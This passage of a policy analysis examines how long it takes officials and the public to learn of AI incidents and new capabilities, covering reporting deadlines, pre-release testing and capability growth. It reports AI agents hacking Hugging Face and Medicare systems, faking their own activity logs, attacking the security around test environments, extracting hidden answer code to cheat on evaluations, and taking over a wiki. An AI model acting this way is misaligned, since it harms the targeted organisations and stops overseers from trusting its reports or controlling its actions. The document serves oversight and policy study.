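The evaluation argument is weaker. The exclusion appears only in the clause on deception, and it covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Arguably, this was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring and the exclusion didn't apply. The state could reply that the episode didn't demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the wording is vague enough to support either side.

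Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, argues that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

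Members of the public, including victims and bystanders, can also report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have used the portal on 16 July, although it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. The state must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

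The EU duties in Article 55 may not have applied to the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI never released. TNW notes that these duties begin once a company places a model on the market, and whether internal use counts is still disputed. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the company's first account distinguished it from the more capable "pre-release" model.

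### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's own targets

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The delay was between 9 and 17 weeks, depending on the exact dates. Even 9 weeks is four times the longest incident-reporting deadline in California, New York or the EU.

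These months alone don't prove that OpenAI missed a legal deadline. They don't show when the company discovered the breach, and neither the two state laws nor the EU Code gives Australia's government a general right to incident reports. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the breach probably fell below California's threshold. It might have fallen under the EU Code's five-day rule if the Code had covered the model and a regulator had considered the breach serious.

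OpenAI has since promised to disclose more voluntarily. In September it acknowledged that it had not made the wiki episode public and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers didn't intend (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Its later targets are reportedly six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. If there are no holidays, six business days is eight to ten calendar days and twelve is sixteen to eighteen.

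The target of six business days is shorter than California's 15 days, but it starts only once a case is ready to disclose. If the company spends two months establishing what happened and then publishes within six business days, it meets the target even though the public waits more than two months.

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Events from those months were 15 to 24 weeks old by then. These ages don't test whether OpenAI meets its targets, because it had published some of the cases earlier and the events predate the targets. Later cases will be a better test if OpenAI publishes both when each one happened and when it was discovered.

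## How long before or after release do officials see a new model?

American officials can get a new model up to 30 days before its release if the developer volunteers it. The documents that California and the EU require arrive around release day, and in the EU the full version can come three weeks later. These channels don't depend on an incident, so they can reveal a capability jump that would never lead to an incident report. But they are all timed relative to release, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then.

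| Arrangement | Voluntary or required | Timing | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | Before and after public release, with no reported minimum number of days | The model, including versions with weaker safeguards |
| US framework under the June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | The model, if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
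| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Before or after release | The model, in some tests with safeguards disabled |
| EU Model Report | Required of companies that signed the Code of Practice | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A confidential document |
| California transparency report | Required | No later than release | A public document |

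Nothing in the table obliges a developer to involve officials before its own staff start using a model.

### Testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, has agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary and as covering every major American frontier lab, although Meta isn't among the five.

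CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before public release and again afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. The companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards, which helps because public versions refuse many dangerous requests, so tests of them partly measure how often they refuse.

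None of these accounts mentions a minimum number of days. If there is none, a company could give the government a model on Monday, release it on Friday and still count as having provided early access. A few days may be enough to run automated tests, but probably not to design a new test for an unexpected ability.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer can also take part by offering less time, such as three days.

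The framework covers only models that pass a threshold for hacking ability, which the National Security Agency sets using a classified benchmark. A model with a sudden gain in biology or AI research wouldn't be covered unless it also passed the hacking threshold. The emphasis on hacking fits the rest of the order, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with the cyber defence of government computer systems.

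Accounts of the order differ on what counts as release. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes government access before a model is released to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes access before public release. The two dates can be months apart, and a company may give a model to partners without ever releasing it to the public.

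The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but didn't disclose the document, the tests or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. So outsiders can't check how many days of access companies have given.

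Officials have influenced releases anyway. By August the White House had told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House had also put export controls on Claude Fable, the public version of Claude Mythos, because it feared foreign adversaries would use the model to attack American companies and infrastructure. The controls came within days of Fable's launch on 9 June. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so either the testers hadn't raised the problem before launch or the decision took longer than the testing, but public accounts don't show which.

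### The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. No British AI law entitles the institute to access a model, so it can't insist on a minimum number of days or on seeing a model before a company's staff do.

Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how long the public can wait for an official result. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios also reports that OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The company unveiled the model on 3 September, according to the Indian news site Mathrubhumi English.

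On 28 September, 25 days after the unveiling, the AI Security Institute published its finding that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. Results from the institute's hardest hacking test followed on 1 December, 89 days after the unveiling. The gap before a published result was shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra because it is a newer version of the model.

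The December test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the models' hacking safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's own staff, or a thief with the model's weights, could do than of what an ordinary customer could.

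The government's information lag was shorter than 89 days, because the institute's researchers are officials and knew the results as soon as the runs finished, perhaps weeks before publication. OpenAI had also announced its own rating in September, so the December publication gave the public independent evidence for a claim the developer had already made.

Some of the wait may have been for harder tests rather than for access to the model. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Once a model can finish a test, the test can't measure how much better the next model is, so the institute had to build harder networks, including Zero Energy. If OpenAI had shared GPT-6 Astra months earlier, the institute might not have had a test hard enough to measure it.

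Earlier access also means that dangerous models are held in more places. If governments want models sooner, with fewer safeguards, their own laboratories will have to contain them. On 1 October the institute published an update on the security of its evaluations, including work that remained to be done. It has also reported that an agent behaved in an unsanctioned way during a routine hacking test.

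### Documents due on release day

An EU Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can extend the deadline by up to 15 business days (three weeks if there are no public holidays), as it can for updates. The Code requires no waiting period between the report and the launch, so officials can receive even an on-time report on the day the model launches.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, give the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Internal use alone therefore doesn't trigger a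 transparency report, although the confidential quarterly summaries may cover it.

A report can also be on time but incomplete. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, to place each new model in a risk tier for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

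OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the documents published with these models gave the tiers. OpenAI instead rated the models under its older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which is the source of GPT-6 Astra's "critical" rating. The company told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

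The complaint looks stronger for loss of control than for hacking. A reader can at least guess which hacking tier a "critical" model belongs in, but according to the Midas Project, the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, so there is no rating to convert into a tier. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the case may depend on whether its framework promised to publish them.

The Midas Project's analysis appeared on 14 September, at least 76 days after the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI had published a document with each model, but anyone relying on those documents still did not have the promised loss-of-control tier.

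### When did officials learn about Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and a leak revealed it to the public about a month later, in late March. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it offered access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

Officials who followed the news could have learned of the model from the leak. The government organisations that tested it knew more, but Anthropic described the testing without identifying them or giving dates. It is therefore unknown when American agencies were briefed, or whether any of them heard about the model before 24 February.

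The June executive order came too late to cover this model. Had its 30-day window applied, and if release to partners counts, a full 30 days of access would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after staff started using the model. If only public release counts, the window would never have started, because Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available.

The earlier draft's 90-day window would have begun on 7 January, 48 days before internal use, so in theory officials would have seen the model before most staff. But Anthropic could hardly have known in January when it would announce a model that it was apparently still preparing for first use. A window counted back from the release date can't be applied until the company has chosen that date.

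If supplying the partners counted as placing the model on the EU market, the Model Report would have been due on 7 April, or on 28 April with the longest allowed delay. By 28 April, staff would have had the model for 63 days.

Officials and staff may also have seen different versions. Staff received an early version on 24 February, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in its system card on the final snapshot. The card describes some troubling actions by early internal versions. An agency that received only the finished model could have tested it thoroughly without seeing that behaviour.

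### Officials heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

The government knew about the weaknesses in internet cryptography before the public did, without any model being released. A reporting duty that starts at release would not yet have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report anything.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give the order of the public announcements:

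- **30 November:** Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered it impractical.
- **2 December:** the National Security Agency issued its public warning, and eight technology companies supported its call for faster encryption upgrades. The agency and two other federal offices also stated that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
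- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries behind the warning were theirs.

The attack announced on 30 November was a separate discovery. The companies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on the newer standards and don't affect those standards. According to Caputo and colleagues, the mixed messages made it hard even for security experts to judge how serious the threat was.

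Officials knew at least three days before the companies' confirmation, and almost certainly longer, since Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted them closely on what to disclose and when. The companies say only that the discoveries came "in recent months". It is not known when each company found the weaknesses, when it told the government, when officials confirmed the findings, or when the models first became capable of finding them.

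The public's wait was partly deliberate. Announcing a weakness before anyone can fix it may help attackers, so it can be reasonable to tell the public later even when officials need to know at once. The transparency report that California requires a company to publish on its website is therefore a poor place to disclose such a finding.

### When release comes late or never

Suppose staff use a model for L days before release, and officials get access w days before release. Officials then start L − w days after staff. The next table gives this delay for Mythos Preview, treating its release to partners as the release date, and for GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for about six months. Both models predate the June order, so the first row shows only what the 30-day window would have meant for them.

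| When officials get the model or the report | Days after internal use began: Mythos Preview | Days after internal use began: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before release | 12 | About 150 |
| On release day | 42 | About 180 |
| Three weeks after release | 63 | About 200 |

The legal timing makes a large difference for Mythos Preview but a small one for GPT-4, because most of GPT-4's delay came from how long OpenAI used the model internally before releasing it. If a company never releases a model, L has no end and the window never opens. A developer could use such a model to build its successor, then release the successor with 30 days' notice and every required document. Officials might then never examine the first model, even though they had good access to the second.

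Tying duties to release could also encourage companies to keep models internal for longer, since release brings paperwork and outside scrutiny that internal use doesn't. The effect is probably weak for now. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios reported in September, and they need products to sell. The incentive would be stronger for a model that was mainly useful for speeding up the company's own research.

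Companies can still involve outsiders before release. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). CAISI could also accept an unreleased model at any stage under its voluntary agreements, but a company that planned no release would have to decide for itself when to contact CAISI.

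## How long can a capability exist before its developer has measured it?

In the cases with usable dates, developers took between a few days and about three months to measure a new ability. Those figures are probably too low, because companies publish the date they recognised an ability but rarely the date the model acquired it. If nobody tests for an ability, it can go unmeasured for as long as the model exists.

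Most legal deadlines start only after this stage, because they run from discovery, awareness or a finished assessment.

### Which version of the model gets tested?

A developer can test any snapshot it saves during training, but early snapshots are hard to test well. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. A pretraining snapshot may contain knowledge that the model can't yet apply, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

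Waiting for the finished model delays measurement, though. Suppose an ability appears on day 60 of a 90-day training run. A company that tests only the final snapshot starts looking for the ability 30 days after it appears. A company that tests a snapshot every two weeks starts within 14 days, provided the unfinished model can already show the ability.

Safeguards can also hide an ability, so Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without them for some of its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview.

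A company could also use saved snapshots to work out when a model gained an ability, by running a new test on older and older versions until one failed. If developers published these dates, outsiders could calculate how long abilities went unmeasured instead of guessing.

### How often do developers test?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to commit to a fixed interval between tests in its current framework. Anthropic's original policy called for tests every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic (2026)).

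The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets a schedule for publishing instead. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already publicly analysed. The policy doesn't limit how long the company can take to make that determination.

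One part of the policy depends less on measurement. Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company knows how it is using a model even if it hasn't finished testing what the model can do.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to test models before deployment. It also writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which leaves the timing open. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

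OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, gives the company more reason to test early. It requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, but during development for one at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI can't meet the second requirement on time unless it tests the model while developing it.

OpenAI has since moved towards checks at set stages. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Checks like these limit the delay in measuring a capability only if the stages are short.

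In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. The company has since revised the framework, so these intervals reflect what it considered practical then and may not match its current commitments.

The EU Code also leaves the interval to the company. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by:

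- the time since the last test
- the computing power used in training
- the stage of development
- who has access to the model
- the computing power the model uses per task
- the tools and systems the model can reach

The company must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations, but a worrying result should lead to a broader or deeper assessment. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and again when certain changes require an updated Model Report. The Code sets no maximum interval between trigger points, so a company could choose one every week or every few months.

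AI capabilities can change a lot between two quarterly tests. The success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles that involve finding hidden text, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November (Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*). A company that tested only in those two months would not have detected the rise until November.

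### How long does a dangerous-capability evaluation take?

GPT-6 Astra has the clearest public dates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests "over the past few days" had shown large gains in hacking. The company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

The firm finding took longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, that the model had reached the Critical level. The extra work shows why an evaluation can take weeks:

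- **A new benchmark:** Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.
- **Expert assessments:** specialists tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

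The 25 days are an upper limit on the extra measuring time, because OpenAI was also building and testing safeguards in those weeks. Some of the delay may have come from the first result, since a company that discovers a dangerous ability may have to slow down its own tests to run them safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until they met stricter security rules.

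OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), two days after the confirmed finding. Officials would have had two days' notice of the release if OpenAI had been required to report only confirmed results at the Critical level, and about four weeks' notice if it had been required to report that it couldn't rule out that level.

A company can run an automated benchmark overnight, but a trial with human participants takes longer because the company has to recruit people and give them time to work. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, for example, included trials of whether the model helped people with virology and other biological tasks.

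OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months, which it spent on further development as well as safety research and risk assessment, according to Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those six months are therefore a poor guide to how long tests take.

### What if the first test misses the ability?

A test can miss an ability that the model has. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools or extra training. When Anthropic reviewed its 2024 tests, it found that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, where the model tries a task several times and only the best attempt is kept.

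Allowing repeated attempts can change a test's result. If a model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The 92 per cent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can check automatically whether an attack worked.

Missed abilities also lengthen the average delay. Suppose a company tests every T weeks, each test takes d weeks, and a test misses an ability that is present with probability q. Each miss costs another T weeks, and the average number of misses before a success is q/(1 − q). If the ability appears at a random moment, then:

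average delay = T/2 + d + T × q/(1 − q)

Not counting the time the test takes, a capability goes undetected for an average of 6.5 weeks if tests are quarterly and never miss it. If they miss it one time in three, the average doubles to 13 weeks, the same as for six-monthly tests that never miss it.

So Anthropic's move from three months to six could have found abilities sooner, on average, only if the rushed tests missed more than a third of them. That threshold would be higher if the careful tests missed some too. If they missed 10 per cent, for example, the rushed tests would have had to miss more than about 42 per cent. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. If it was right, the longer interval probably slowed detection, although the results may have been more reliable and the company could still test early. Three extra days had been enough to improve the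 2024 tests, but the new interval allowed about 13 extra weeks.

The formula is optimistic in treating each test as an independent chance to detect an ability, because a company that repeats the same method will tend to miss the same ability again. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that tests can miss abilities, and treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

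OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of slow measurement, although it concerns a tendency more than a skill. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation the agents had been running. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs.

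OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June. On 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in, and on 1 September it published the test result. It therefore measured this tendency between 20 and 92 days after the preview, depending on the exact dates. The delay was longer if counted from the start of internal use.

Developers can also be slow to detect a capability when they expect too little of a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that monitors only the models it expects to be dangerous is likely to miss the jumps that nobody predicted.

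OpenAI now runs automated detectors on every token (a word or piece of a word) that its stronger models produce during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This could cut the time to notice misbehaviour from weeks to minutes, but it can't reveal a skill that the model never uses.

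### Gains that arrive after training

New tools, more computing time per task or many copies working together can make even a thorough test out of date without any change to the model's weights. The delay between a capability existing and its developer measuring it then starts again.

In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* cited more frequent model improvements as a reason for more frequent testing. Advances in reasoning had made these improvements possible, sometimes without a major new training run. A schedule based only on training runs would miss improvements made without a new run, so the Code's trigger points can also depend on tools and on computing power per task.

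Groups of agents are harder to test. A test of one agent doesn't measure what hundreds can do when they share discoveries and divide the work, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a group. A company also can't test every combination of tools, computing budget and team size, because there are far too many.

A new use for a model can follow within weeks of its release. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the existing model. OpenAI may have tested them earlier, but anyone relying on the system card had to wait until then for that information.

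### Why is one striking result quicker to recognise than a broad improvement?

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is the classic logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Most computer scientists had believed that every method would need exponential time in the worst case, but the new algorithm does not. The result was public about ten days later.

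Those ten days include checking and writing up the result, so recognising it probably took less time. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how many attempts the model made or which prompts it received. The model also couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had published one. The previously unknown browser flaws that Astra found were similarly convincing, because running an attack on a real program shows whether it works.

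The model found the algorithm on 16 October, but it may have been able to find it weeks earlier if someone had given it the problem. A fast announcement shows that the company recognised the result quickly, but the ability could be much older.

A broad rise in research ability takes longer to establish because no single success can prove it. The company has to compare performance across many tasks and then work out whether AI caused the improvement. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

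In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would bring two years' worth of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

The difference between normal and doubled progress is small at first but ninefold after a year. After one month, normal progress gives a gain of about 1.2-fold and doubled progress about 1.4-fold. If the company's estimates could be off by 50 per cent, the faster trend would take a little over two months to stand out from the normal one. (The ratio between the trends grows as 9^t, where t is in years, and reaches 1.5 after about 0.18 years.) The 50 per cent is only an illustration, but any realistic measurement error would cause some delay.

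The company then has to rule out other causes, such as more staff or more computing power. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains exceeded the earlier trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In February 2026, it had already written that ruling out that a model had crossed its previous AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

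Anthropic can act before the trend is certain, because its policy also counts a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed. But two careful teams with the same early data could disagree for months about whether to expect one.

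## How fast could AI capabilities jump?

The best-known measure of AI capabilities, the length of the tasks that models can finish, has doubled every three to seven months. Progress could speed up a lot once AI does all the research that improves AI. In one published model, the pace rises tenfold within about a year and a half of that point, but the data behind the model are also consistent with progress slowing down.

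In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI would need to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave governments time to write laws and build new institutions. A fast one could be over before most people noticed. In a moderate takeoff, officials could react but would have little time to work out how.

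Measurements can't yet show which of these lies ahead, because AI hasn't reached human level at everything, but they do show how fast AI is improving and whether that pace is increasing.

### How do researchers measure the speed of progress?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

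In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Period | Test version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.1, with older results for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
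| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress has clearly sped up, but the exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent models scored higher.

Long tasks are a particular problem because version 1.1 had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That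 interval ranges from barely above the previous leader's five hours to far above Cotra's forecast for December.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

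In November, METR published a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. This is slower than the 89-day doubling, but the tasks differ, so the gap isn't evidence of a slowdown.

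The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's models therefore gained about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, 12 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and 21 a year from GPT-5.5 to Astra. The last figure is the least certain because it covers only four months and the error range for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155 to 166.

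### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

General benchmarks don't show how much AI helps to build better AI. Three newer measures look at this more directly:

- **Research tasks at OpenAI:** in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided. It rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.
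- **Research work at Anthropic:** the share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, as Chan and colleagues report from the company's figures.
- **Choosing experiments:** Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

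The two companies measured their own work, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what to delegate. OpenAI's figures understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks as their trust grew, and overstate it if staff learned to pick tasks that suit agents. TasteVal compares models on the same tasks, but eight tasks over ten months is a small sample.

None of this shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR tried to estimate that at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, where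 AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR also notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The central estimate matches the doubling in speed that Anthropic's policy treats as a sign of automated AI research. But the policy may use a different baseline, and the estimate's range starts at 1.3, so it doesn't show whether the company has reached that point.

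### When is fast progress a jump?

A capability can grow very fast without jumping if it grows at the rate people expect. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an official can use last year's figures to estimate what this year's models can do, even if no developer files a report, but the estimate will be wrong if growth departs from that trend.

Models' ability to answer questions without first writing out their reasoning may have broken from its earlier trend in 2026. Researchers care about this because written reasoning is easier to monitor than what happens inside a model. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) measures this ability across 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50 per cent reliability, questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled about once a year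 since 2019, and the researchers' central forecast was that it could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

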